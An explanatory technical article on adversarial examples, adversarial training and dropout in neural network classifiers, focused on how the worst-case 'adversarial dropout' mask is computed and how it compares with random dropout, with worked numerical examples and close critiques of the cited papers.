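# Adversarial examples and the removal of hidden units: worst-case dropout and neural network robustness

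## Adversarial examples, dropout and learning from unlabelled data

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Such classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail under small, deliberate interference. One method is to alter the input slightly so that the classifier errs; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Another is to leave the input alone and switch off a few of the network's hidden units, the elements of its intermediate layers, choosing those whose absence does the most damage. Dropout, an older and common training technique, switches off hidden units at random to reduce mistakes on new data. Adversarial dropout replaces the random choice with a search for the most damaging one. Its inventors also applied it to partly labelled data, borrowing from existing methods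 of learning without labels.

### A classifier in two parts

A network computes in layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a single number, its activation. Cut the network at one of these layers and it falls into a lower part, which turns the input x into a vector h(x) of activations, and an upper part u, which turns those activations into class probabilities:

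f(x) = u(h(x))

*Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2017) splits the network this way, which makes the two kinds of interference easier to compare. An adversarial example changes x before it reaches the lower part, while removing units changes h(x), the lower part's output.

Training means adjusting the weights, written θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the training program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input pixels or the hidden activations while the weights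 stay fixed, and almost every attack below depends on this.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers and named them. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign x + r to class l while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to find approximate solutions. They report finding adversarial examples for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

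In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, two small networks misclassified 1.64% and 1.54% of the test images. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors in either network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of images. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random sampling is a very poor way to find the harmful directions. Some of the perturbations also worked on the network they weren't designed for. Of the images crafted against one network, 20.3% misled the other, though only 6.6% did so the other way round.

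The size of a perturbation r is measured with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while changing only one pixel by 0.1 gives 0.1 under both. An attack's budget, written ε, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to.

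Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper attack by thinking about linear models. Suppose the output is a weighted sum w·x. Adding r changes it by w·r, and if no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight of magnitude a, the output grows by εan. The budget per pixel stays the same as images get bigger, but the effect grows with the number of pixels, so a lot of invisible changes can add up to one big one. For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of w:

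x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation. Under an L2 budget, the corresponding step is ε times the gradient divided by its length. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave nearly linearly, contrary to the earlier guess that extreme nonlinearity caused adversarial examples.

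The linear picture gets worse as the budget grows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that larger successful perturbations line up less and less well with the gradient at the original image, and that some even point against it. A better attack therefore takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

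xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the allowed region around the original image. The attacker usually starts from a random point in that region. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better. Their evidence is empirical and covers only the networks they tested, so an isolated, much higher peak may still exist.

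### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

The training program approximates the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by running PGD against the current network for every image in a batch. It then works on the outer minimum by updating the weights with the perturbed images as the data. This update may not lower the outer quantity, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss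 still fell steadily in the experiments.

The quality of the inner search matters a lot. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Training on random perturbations works even less well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on FGSM examples and, as a control, another on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, while the control misclassified 86.2%, hardly better than no defence. They argue that random noise is on average unrelated to any particular direction, so most of it does not move the image in the direction that causes errors.

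### Random dropout

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network to do well on its training data but worse on new data. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it, and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) described it more fully. Dropout repeats the following procedure each time a training example comes up.

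1. Draw a mask m, a vector with one entry per hidden unit. Each entry is independently 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
2. Multiply the activations by the mask, entry by entry. Units with a 0 now contribute nothing.
3. Multiply the surviving activations by 1/(1−p).
4. Compute the output u(h(x) ⊙ m/(1−p)), where ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product, and update the weights by backpropagation through the thinned network.

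Take four units with activations 0.8, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4, let p be 0.5, and suppose the mask comes out as 1, 0, 0, 1. The upper part receives 1.6, 0, 0 and 0.8. The rescaling keeps the average right: a unit survives with probability 1−p, so its expected contribution equals its original activation. At test time the network therefore runs whole, with no mask and no correction. PyTorch's *Dropout* page documents this version for users of that software library. Hinton and colleagues originally left the activations alone during training and halved the outgoing weights at test time, which comes to the same thing with suitable adjustments to the learning rate and starting weights. (Readers who go back to the 2014 paper should know that its p is the probability of keeping a unit.)

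One justification for dropout is that it reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of a few specific other units, which works on the training data but tends to fail on new data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of others. As evidence, Srivastava and colleagues compared the features that two small networks learned when trained to reconstruct MNIST images. Individual units in the network trained with dropout detected edges, strokes and spots, while most units in the other network detected nothing recognisable on their own, although the two networks reconstructed the images about equally well.

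The other justification for dropout is that averaging the predictions of many models usually works better than relying on one. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ thinned subnetworks, one for each possible mask, all sharing the same weights. At test time, the full network replaces the average over these subnetworks. Hinton and colleagues state that for a network with one hidden layer and a standard output layer, the full network gives exactly the geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions. For deeper networks it gives an approximation, which seems to be a good one. In a test on MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the full network.

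On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors, and dropping out half the hidden units reduced this to about 130. With only 100 or 500 training images, though, Srivastava and colleagues saw no improvement, because the network could memorise that few images despite the noise.

### Learning from unlabelled data

Raw images are easy to collect, but labelling them takes human effort. Semi-supervised learning therefore trains on a small labelled set together with a much larger unlabelled one. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) puts the labelled share at typically 1 to 10%. Unlabelled examples can help only if the arrangement of the inputs carries information about the classes. The usual assumption is that inputs form clusters and that members of a cluster mostly share a class. If so, the boundary between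 classes should run through the sparse regions between clusters, and a small change to an input shouldn't change the prediction. Training can encourage this stability without labels by penalising the network whenever two slightly different versions of the same computation give different outputs.

The Π model, from Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, gets its two versions from randomness. It passes each input through the network twice, under two independent dropout masks m₁ and m₂, and the loss for one input is

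−log f(x, m₁)[y] + w(t) · ‖f(x, m₁) − f(x, m₂)‖² / C

where C is the number of classes, f(x, m₁)[y] is the probability given to the correct class, and the first term applies only if x has a label. The original method also adds random noise to the input and can shift or flip the image differently in each pass. The weight w(t) starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data. Laine and Aila found this slow rise very important, since otherwise the network easily gets stuck in a state where its predictions are consistent and meaningless. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labels for 50,000 training images, the Π model cut the share of misclassified test images from 35.56% to 16.55%, without any shifting or flipping. With all 50,000 labels the gain was much smaller, from 7.33% to 6.90%.

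Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, replaces the random disturbance with the worst one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, argue that smoothing a network equally in all directions leaves it exposed in the few directions where it is most sensitive, and that the pressure should go there. Ordinary adversarial training needs the true label to define the worst direction. VAT uses the network's own current prediction as a stand-in, hence "virtual", and for each input, labelled or not, it adds the penalty

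D[ f(x), f(x + r*) ], where r* maximises D[ f(x), f(x + r) ] over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

to the usual loss on labelled examples. D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, equal to zero when they agree, and the program holds the first f(x) fixed during the update.

An FGSM-style step cannot find r* from r = 0, because the two distributions are identical there, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The direction has to come from the curvature of D instead. According to the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), the worst direction for small r is the dominant eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D. Power iteration finds this direction quickly by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the matrix and rescaling it. Miyato and colleagues put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training.

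### Clean error and robust accuracy

Clean error is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size. Dropout, the Π model and VAT were all designed to reduce clean error, at least in the experiments above.

A network can have a low error on clean images and still fail on adversarial ones. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way to a clean error of 0.8%, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks had a clean error of 4.8% after ordinary training. Adversarial training of the same design raised the clean error to 12.7%, but the network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same network scored 56.1% under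 FGSM, so any figure for accuracy under attack has to name the attack. These results are from 2017, and only the pattern matters here.

Adversarial training sometimes improves both clean error and robustness. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, it lowered clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten test images. A larger network trained the same way reached about 0.78% and resisted FGSM much better than without adversarial training, though they didn't test it against a multi-step attack. Random dropout also lowers clean error, but Goodfellow and colleagues report that it gives no significant protection against adversarial examples. Park and colleagues judged their worst-case masks by clean error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which doesn't show how the network would perform under PGD.

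## How the worst-case dropout mask is found

For each training example, adversarial dropout uses the current weights to compute a mask meant to push the network's output as far as possible from a target. There are too many masks to try them all, so the practical method scores each hidden unit once and sorts the scores.

### The definition and the need for a budget

Let b be the base mask, m any other mask over the same H hidden units, and f(x, m) = u(h(x) ⊙ m) the network's output under mask m. Park and colleagues, in the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2018, define the worst-case mask as

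m* = the mask m that maximises D[ g, f(x, m) ], subject to ‖b − m‖₂ ≤ δH

D measures the difference between two outputs. The base mask b is an ordinary random dropout mask, and δ limits how far the worst-case mask can differ from it. The target g is the true label in the supervised version and the network's own output under the base mask, f(x, b), in the version for unlabelled data. The definition omits the usual dropout rescaling by 1/(1−p).

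Without a budget limiting changes to the mask, the search could switch off the whole layer. The upper part would then receive zeros whatever the input, and backpropagation could not carry any learning signal to the lower part. Park and colleagues give this as their reason for the budget. Even a search that left some units on could remove every unit that supports the correct class, and the network would then be trained to give an answer that no remaining unit supports. Park and colleagues say the worst-case mask should differ only infinitesimally from the base mask, but a vector of ones and zeros can't change by less than one entry, so in practice the budget allows a small number of flips, each removing a kept unit or restoring a removed one.

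With 100 hidden units and a budget of at most five flips, there are about 79 million possible masks, and training requires a new worst-case mask for every example at every step. Park and colleagues list three obstacles to an exact solution: no formula gives the worst-case mask directly, the budget limits which masks are allowed, and the entries must be 0 or 1, which rules out ordinary gradient methods.

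### Scoring all the units at once

Their way round this is to let the mask entries take any value between 0 and 1 for a moment, so that D has a gradient with respect to them. They then replace D with its first-order approximation around the all-ones mask, the mask that keeps every unit:

D(m) ≈ D(1) + Σᵢ (mᵢ − 1) · Jᵢ, where Jᵢ = ∂D/∂mᵢ at m = 1

The upper part of the network receives zᵢ = hᵢmᵢ from unit i. By the chain rule, ∂D/∂mᵢ = hᵢ · ∂D/∂zᵢ, and at the all-ones mask z is simply h. So, with the target held fixed,

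J = h ⊙ ∇ₕD

The influence score Jᵢ of unit i is its activation times the gradient of the divergence D with respect to that activation. Removing unit i from the full network changes D by about −Jᵢ, so removal increases D when the score is negative and decreases it when the score is positive. One backward pass through the upper part of the network gives the scores of all H units, which makes the method practical.

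The search compares masks near b, so the quantity that matters is the change from b:

D(m) − D(b) ≈ Σᵢ (mᵢ − bᵢ) · Jᵢ

Restoring a removed unit adds Jᵢ to the approximate divergence, and removing a kept unit subtracts Jᵢ. Unchanged units have no effect on it.

Expanding around b itself doesn't work when the target is the network's own output f(x, b), because every influence score at b is then zero. VAT can't take a gradient step from r = 0 for the same reason, so it uses the curvature of D. Park and colleagues instead expand around the all-ones mask, where the gradient is usually not zero because the full network and the thinned one give different outputs. This is similar to VAT's remedy when the outputs are close enough for D to be roughly quadratic. The gradient at the all-ones mask is then the matrix of second derivatives times the vector 1 − b, which amounts to one step of power iteration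 with 1 − b as the trial vector.

The remedy depends on the base mask b having some zeros. If b keeps every unit, the two masks are identical and the scores are zero again. The July 2017 preprint by Park and colleagues mentions, however, that the gradient is not zero when the network has another source of randomness, such as a second noisy layer, because two passes under the same mask then give different outputs.

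Moving the expansion point also means that the scores are computed for a larger network than those the search compares. If random dropout removes half the units, the all-ones mask keeps about twice as many units active as b does, and a unit's importance can differ greatly between the larger network and the smaller ones. When the target is the true label, the gradient at b is usually nonzero, so the search could use it, but the paper uses the all-ones mask in both cases.

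### Algorithm 1

Given the scores, Park and colleagues find the mask with a short procedure, which they call Algorithm 1.

1. Sort the units by the size of their influence score, |Jᵢ|, from largest to smallest.
2. Start from m = b.
3. Take the next unit in the list. If m has removed it and its score is positive, restore it. If m keeps it and its score is negative, remove it. Otherwise leave it alone.
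4. Repeat step 3 until the distance from b exceeds the budget or the list runs out.

Park and colleagues describe the task as a 0/1 knapsack problem, which means choosing items of different values and weights to maximise the total value without exceeding a weight limit. Knapsack problems are hard in general because a valuable item may be too heavy to be worth including. Here the items are flips, and every flip weighs the same. Taking the most valuable flips first is therefore optimal, since swapping a chosen flip for one left out can't raise the total. A plain sort solves the linearised problem exactly, although Park and colleagues refer to dynamic programming.

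The printed loop checks the budget before each flip and continues when the distance is exactly at the limit, so it can make one flip too many. The preprint also sorts the scores in ascending order, which would flip the least influential units first, but the conference version sorts them correctly.

The remaining error comes from the linearisation, because the gradient describes only very small changes, while a flip takes an entry from 1 to 0. Each unit's score is also computed as if all the others were present, so the scores don't show when one unit can make up for the loss of another. Suppose two units both have activation 1, and the upper part adds their activations, caps the sum at 1 and multiplies the result by 2. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other still reaches the cap, so both influence scores are zero. Removing both lowers the output by 2. Algorithm 1 would keep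 both units and use its budget on some third unit with a small negative score.

### A worked example with four units

Suppose a layer has four hidden units, and the part of the network above it computes one weighted sum of their activations, the score s. The classifier is right when s is positive, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). With all four units present, s = 2 − 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is −1/(1 + e^1.8), or about −0.142. Multiplying this derivative by each unit's weight gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that unit's activation.

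| Unit | Activation | Weight | Gradient | Influence score | Base mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.142 | −0.284 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.227 | −0.113 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0.426 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 4 has by far the largest gradient, but its influence score is zero because its activation is already zero and removing it changes nothing. Unit 3 has a larger gradient than unit 1 but a smaller score because its activation is smaller.

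The base mask (1, 0, 1, 1) leaves out unit 2, which pushes the score toward the wrong class, so the thinned network starts with a score of 2.8 and a loss of 0.059. Algorithm 1 first removes unit 1, because it is present and has a negative score. The network's score falls to 0.8 and the loss rises to 0.371. The algorithm then restores unit 2, because it is absent and has a positive score. This takes the network's score to −0.2 and the loss to 0.798, so the classifier is wrong after two flips. Of the six possible pairs of flips from this base mask, only this one takes the score below zero.

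The decisive flip here restored a dropped unit. When the base mask happens to have removed a harmful unit, restoring it can do the most damage, so a worst-case mask does not always drop more units than the base mask.

The linear approximation underestimates how much the two flips raise the loss. It predicts increases of 0.284 and 0.142, but the actual increases are 0.312 and 0.427, because the logistic loss gets steeper as the score s falls. The ranking is still right, since each unit adds a fixed amount to s and the loss always rises when s falls. With several nonlinear layers above the mask, the ranking could also be wrong.

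### How many flips the budget allows

The constraint ‖b − m‖₂ ≤ δH fits badly with the text around it. Each flip adds 1 to the squared distance between two binary masks, so k flips give an L2 distance of √k. Taken literally, the constraint allows up to (δH)² flips. If δH = 5, that is 25 flips, whereas reading δH as a count would allow 5.

Most of the evidence favours reading the constraint as a count. Park and colleagues describe it as a limit on the number of differences between the masks. Later in the paper, they apply the method to linear regression, dropping input features under the constraint ‖m − 1‖₂ ≤ k, and state that k is the number of features dropped. A literal L2 norm would allow k² features to be dropped. In the preprint, they write the constraint as (1/H)‖b − m‖ ≤ δ and call the left-hand side a mean difference, which suggests the share of mask entries that differ.

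Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks that process sequences, and their notation is different again. The main text limits the L2 norm to δ, while the appendix limits it to δH. They explain δ = 0.03 as a change of at most 3% from the base mask. The formula in the main text can't literally mean this, because a single flip already gives a norm of 1.

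Three settings from the two papers show how much depends on this. The autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input.

| Experiment | Hidden units H | δ | Flips if δH is a count | Flips if δH limits the L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder on MNIST (2018) | 256 | 0.3 | 76 | all 256 |
| Recurrent network on MNIST (2019) | 100 | 0.03 | 3 | 9 |
| Recurrent network on film reviews (2019) | 1,024 | 0.04 | 40 | all 1,024 |

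Under the literal reading, the constraint stops excluding anything once H reaches 1/δ², which is 400 units for δ = 0.05. In two of the three settings, the search could therefore drop every unit in the layer, which the budget is meant to prevent. The sensible interpretation is that δ is the largest share of mask entries that may flip. The TensorFlow code for the 2018 paper, *Adversarial Dropout*, includes an example CIFAR-10 command that sets δ to 0.05. A limit of 5% of the entries would be plausible, but the command alone doesn't show how the program measures the distance. Comparing values of δ between implementations requires checking how each one measures it.

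### Recomputing the scores

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and feeds the activations of its hidden units back into the same units at the next step. Dropping different units at every step would disrupt the information the network carries forward, so Park and colleagues apply one mask to the whole sequence. A unit's influence score is then the sum of its effects over all the steps, which backpropagation through the sequence computes automatically.

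They also recompute the scores during the search, because a flip changes the network and the old scores may no longer be accurate. Their version splits the budget into K equal parts. In each of K rounds, it computes the scores at the current mask and flips entries until it has used one part of the budget. With K = 1 this is close to the original search, and the computation grows in proportion to K. Each round ranks the units by (1 − 2mᵢ) · Jᵢ, the expected gain from flipping unit i whichever state it is in. Unlike Algorithm 1, the printed procedure doesn't check that this gain is positive, so with a large budget it could make flips that lower the divergence.

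Recomputing the scores each round only partly helps with two units that back each other up. Once one is removed, the other's score jumps, and the search can find it in the next round. But while both are present, both have scores of zero, so nothing leads the search to either one.

The zero-gradient problem recurs here because the base mask in these experiments is the whole network and the target is its own output. For the digit task, Park and colleagues flip one randomly chosen mask entry before computing the scores. In their text experiments they start from the full mask, since those networks also apply random dropout to the word vectors, so two passes differ anyway.

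One of their experiments tests whether the search finds damaging masks. They trained a network with random dropout to classify MNIST images, given one pixel at a time, and then tested it under 500 random masks and 500 masks from the search. The random masks dropped each unit with a probability of 3%, and the search could flip up to 3% of the units. Accuracy was lower under the masks from the search, so the search does better than chance, but the experiment doesn't show how close it comes to the true worst case. That could be checked for this network, because 100 units and up to three flips give only about 167,000 masks, few enough to try them all on a sample of images.

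The benefit of a second round of scoring varied between tasks. Raising K from 1 to 2 lowered clean error from 0.705% to 0.644% on the pixel-by-pixel digits and from 6.155% to 6.005% on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The error fell from 5.046% to 5.030% on digits with the pixels in a shuffled order and from 5.622% to 5.603% on reviews of electronic products, but both changes were well within the variation between repeated runs. Applying the mask to the recurrent connections made a larger difference on IMDB, where the error was 6.471% with the mask only on the last hidden state, as in the original method. None of these figures measures robustness to attacks.

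### Dropping whole channels

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each layer consists of channels. A channel is a grid of activations showing how strongly one learned filter responds at each position in the image. In *Drop to Adapt*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2019) used adversarial dropout for domain adaptation, which means making a classifier work on a new kind of image that has no labels. They wanted masks that remove entire channels.

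The derivation is in Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Drop to Adapt*. It starts from the same first-order approximation, with one mask entry for every position in every channel, and then requires all the entries of a channel to be equal. The score of a channel becomes the sum of the influence scores at its positions:

sᵢ = Σ Jⱼ over all positions j in channel i

Positive and negative scores within a channel can cancel, which is correct to first order because removing the channel removes its harmful and helpful positions together. Each channel counts as one flip, so sorting still solves the linearised problem exactly. However, the linear approximation must now hold over a larger change, since one flip changes hundreds or thousands of activations at once.

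Lee and colleagues set separate budgets for channels and for single units in fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from all the units below. The channel budget was 5% for small images, 1% for a larger object-recognition benchmark and 2% for labelling the pixels of street scenes. The single-unit budget, where they used one, was 10%. In most experiments the budget grew towards its maximum in proportion to the number of passes through the data, which steadied the training and exposed the network to disturbances of different sizes. In one of the object-recognition experiments they set the budget to grow over 30 passes but trained for only 20, so it would have ended at about two-thirds of its stated maximum.

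### A learned masker for graph edges

All these searches start afresh for every input. *EdgeMask-DG* (Bhattacharya and Manwani, 2026) instead trains a second network to produce the masks, which act on the edges of a graph rather than on hidden units. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with messages from its neighbours. It often does worse on a new graph whose links follow a different pattern. *EdgeMask-DG* aims to improve accuracy on these unfamiliar graphs, which is a different goal from reducing clean error in the usual sense or resisting attacks.

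For every edge, the masker takes the features of the two nodes that it joins and returns a number s between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies the message along the edge by s, so a mask can weaken an edge as well as cut it. Training alternates between the two networks. In the citation experiments the program updates the classifier five times to lower its loss L under the current masks, and then updates the masker once to lower

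−L + λ · mean(s)

The masker keeps its weights from one step to the next, so it learns a general rule for which edges to weaken and can produce a mask in a single pass. However, it can tailor the mask to a particular graph only by using the node features.

The penalty λ · mean(s) grows with the number of edges the masker keeps, so it pushes the masker to cut more of them. A flip budget instead limits how far a mask may move from its starting point. Bhattacharya and Manwani describe the penalty as having the opposite effect, writing that it stops the masker from simply masking a large number of edges. But their formal version of the constraint puts an upper limit on mean(s), which a mask that cuts every edge satisfies.

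They also analyse a linearised version of the problem, expanded around the mask that cuts every edge. Its solution keeps an edge if the derivative of the loss with respect to that edge's s exceeds λ divided by the number of edges, and cuts it otherwise. This is the sign rule of Algorithm 1 with a higher threshold and no limit on the number of flips. The masker therefore keeps edges that raise the classifier's loss and cuts those that lower it. An adversary should do this, but it is hard to reconcile with their account of the masker as a filter that removes unreliable links.

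The full method first adds edges between nodes with similar features and then applies the masker to the enlarged graph. On three citation networks, with two used for training and the third for testing, it reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 73.81, against 73.28 for the best earlier method. On Cora, another citation dataset, accuracy on the worst test graph rose from 74.2% to 78.0%. On Facebook-100, a set of university friendship networks, its average accuracy was 52.1%, below the 52.8% of ordinary training, and its worst-case accuracy of 45.4% was the lowest of all the methods compared. Bhattacharya and Manwani suggest that node features in these networks carry too little information to build useful extra edges. The strength of the penalty, λ, made little difference in one citation experiment, where F1 scores stayed between 70.6 and 71.8 for values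 from 0 to 0.1, with no steady trend.

How much of the gain comes from the adversarial masks is less clear. When the method's two parts were tested separately and together, masking alone raised the accuracy of an existing training method by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on the original graphs. Adding edges without masking raised it more, by 1.3 to 3.7 points, and masking the enlarged graphs then added at most another 1.1. But in a separate table in the same paper, the extra edges lowered that method's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points on six datasets where they raised it in the first comparison. Bhattacharya and Manwani rely on the second table for their claim that the masks are what makes the extra edges useful. The first comparison also didn't include random masks, so it can't separate the effect of choosing the worst edges from the effect of weakening edges at all.

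## Training with worst-case masks on labelled data, compared with random dropout

When every training example has a label, adversarial dropout computes the ordinary dropout loss, then computes the loss again under the worst-case mask and adds the two. Park and colleagues reported small reductions in clean error with this method, on images in 2018 and for recurrent networks in 2019. The 2019 paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect these reductions, but it depends on a condition that almost no random mask satisfies in the one experiment described in enough detail to check.

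### The loss and one training step

For an image x with correct class y, the training loss is

−log f(x, b)[y] − λ · log f(x, m*)[y]

The first term is the ordinary loss under the base mask b, and training on it alone would be random dropout. The second is the same loss under the worst-case mask m*, multiplied by λ. Suppose λ is 1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under b and 0.6 under m*. The two terms are then 0.105 and 0.511. The second term also contributes more to the weight update. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score, before scores are converted to probabilities, is the probability minus 1, so it is −0.1 under b and −0.4 under m*.

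If the flip budget δ is zero, the two masks are the same and the loss is 1 + λ times the dropout loss, so the flips are the only new part of the method.

One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a base mask at random, run the network under it and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Run the upper part of the network with every unit present, and backpropagate as far as the masked layer to get the influence scores.
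3. Flip entries of the base mask with Algorithm 1.
4. Run the upper part again under the new mask and compute the second loss.
5. Add the two losses, backpropagate with both masks fixed and update the weights.

An ordinary training step runs the upper part of the network once forwards and once backwards, while a step with worst-case masks runs it three times each way. The amount of extra computation depends on where the mask sits. In the CIFAR-10 network of Park and colleagues, the mask acts on the last 128 units, with only one small layer above them. If all the passes share the lower part's output, the extra computation is negligible. If each pass draws fresh noise in the lower layers, those layers have to run again too. In a recurrent network, the passes can't share the lower part's output in this way, because the mask acts at every step of the sequence. Each round of scoring then takes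 a full pass forwards and backwards, as does the second loss, so training with K rounds of scoring takes about K + 2 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Park and colleagues introduce the second term gradually. Its weight rises from under 1% of its final value to the full value over the first 30 of 100 passes through the data on MNIST, and over the first 80 of 300 on CIFAR-10. This seems sensible, since influence scores from a barely trained network are a poor guide to which units will matter later.

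### An average over masks and a maximum over nearby ones

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, describe random dropout as minimising an expected loss,

average over m of −log f(x, m)[y]

which the program estimates with a single random mask per example. The probability of each mask is fixed in advance and has nothing to do with the input. The second term in adversarial dropout instead has the form

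average over b of [ maximum over m near b of −log f(x, m)[y] ]

The program still averages over random base masks, but it trains on the worst mask it can find in the neighbourhood of each one. That mask depends on the input, so a 3 and an 8 generally get different ones. It also depends on the current weights, so the same image and base mask can lead to a different worst mask on the next pass.

Random dropout rarely produces any particular damaging combination of dropped units. If each unit is dropped with probability 0.1, three given units are all dropped in about one draw in a thousand. A search allowed three flips can remove those three units for every example where removing them does the most damage.

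The worst-case mask must stay close to the base mask, however. On MNIST, Park and colleagues apply the mask to 2,048 units, drop half of them at random and allow 10 flips. Two independent random masks would differ in about 1,024 entries, so the worst-case mask is still almost entirely random. On CIFAR-10, the base mask keeps all 128 units and the search removes up to 6. This experiment therefore tests worst-case flips on a layer without random dropout, although lower layers still use it.

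Park and colleagues argue that the worst-case mask tends to cover the units that contribute most to the correct answer, which gives neglected units a chance to learn. The loss under m* is larger, so the remaining units receive a stronger error signal and have to make up for the missing ones. At best this keeps weak units from dying, because it can't revive a unit that is already dead. A ReLU unit, the usual kind, is dead when its weighted sum is negative for every training input. It then always outputs zero, and neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive any gradient from the loss, whatever the mask.

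### Linear regression

Park and colleagues compare adversarial dropout with adversarial training in linear regression, which is simple enough to work out both penalties by hand. The model predicts a number y with the weighted sum x·w, and its loss on one example is e², where e = y − x·w is the error. The gradient of this loss with respect to feature j is ∇ⱼ = −2e·wⱼ. The mask removes input features because the model has no hidden units.

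Adversarial training with FGSM moves each feature by δ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so rⱼ = δ · sign(∇ⱼ). The error becomes e − r·w, and its square is

e² + δ · Σⱼ |∇ⱼ| + (r·w)²

The middle term comes from −2e·(r·w), which equals Σⱼ rⱼ∇ⱼ. It penalises the gradient of every feature, scaled by δ.

Adversarial dropout sets a group S of features to zero. The search picks those whose influence scores xⱼ∇ⱼ are most negative, up to k of them. Their contributions disappear from the prediction, so the error becomes e + Σ xⱼwⱼ over S, and its square is

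e² + Σ |xⱼ∇ⱼ| over S + (Σ xⱼwⱼ over S)²

The middle term is now −Σ xⱼ∇ⱼ, and the absolute value is correct because the search removes only features with negative scores. Park and colleagues describe both results as the original loss plus an L1 penalty, which adds absolute values, and an L2 penalty, which adds squares. But both expressions are perfect squares:

- adversarial training: (|e| + δ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|)²
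- adversarial dropout: (|e| + Σ |xⱼwⱼ| over S)²

Under adversarial training, every feature with a nonzero weight adds to the penalty, and the amount doesn't depend on the feature's value in the example. Adversarial dropout penalises at most k features, and each adds the size of its contribution to the prediction. The strength of adversarial dropout is therefore set by a whole number, k, while that of adversarial training is set by a continuous size, δ.

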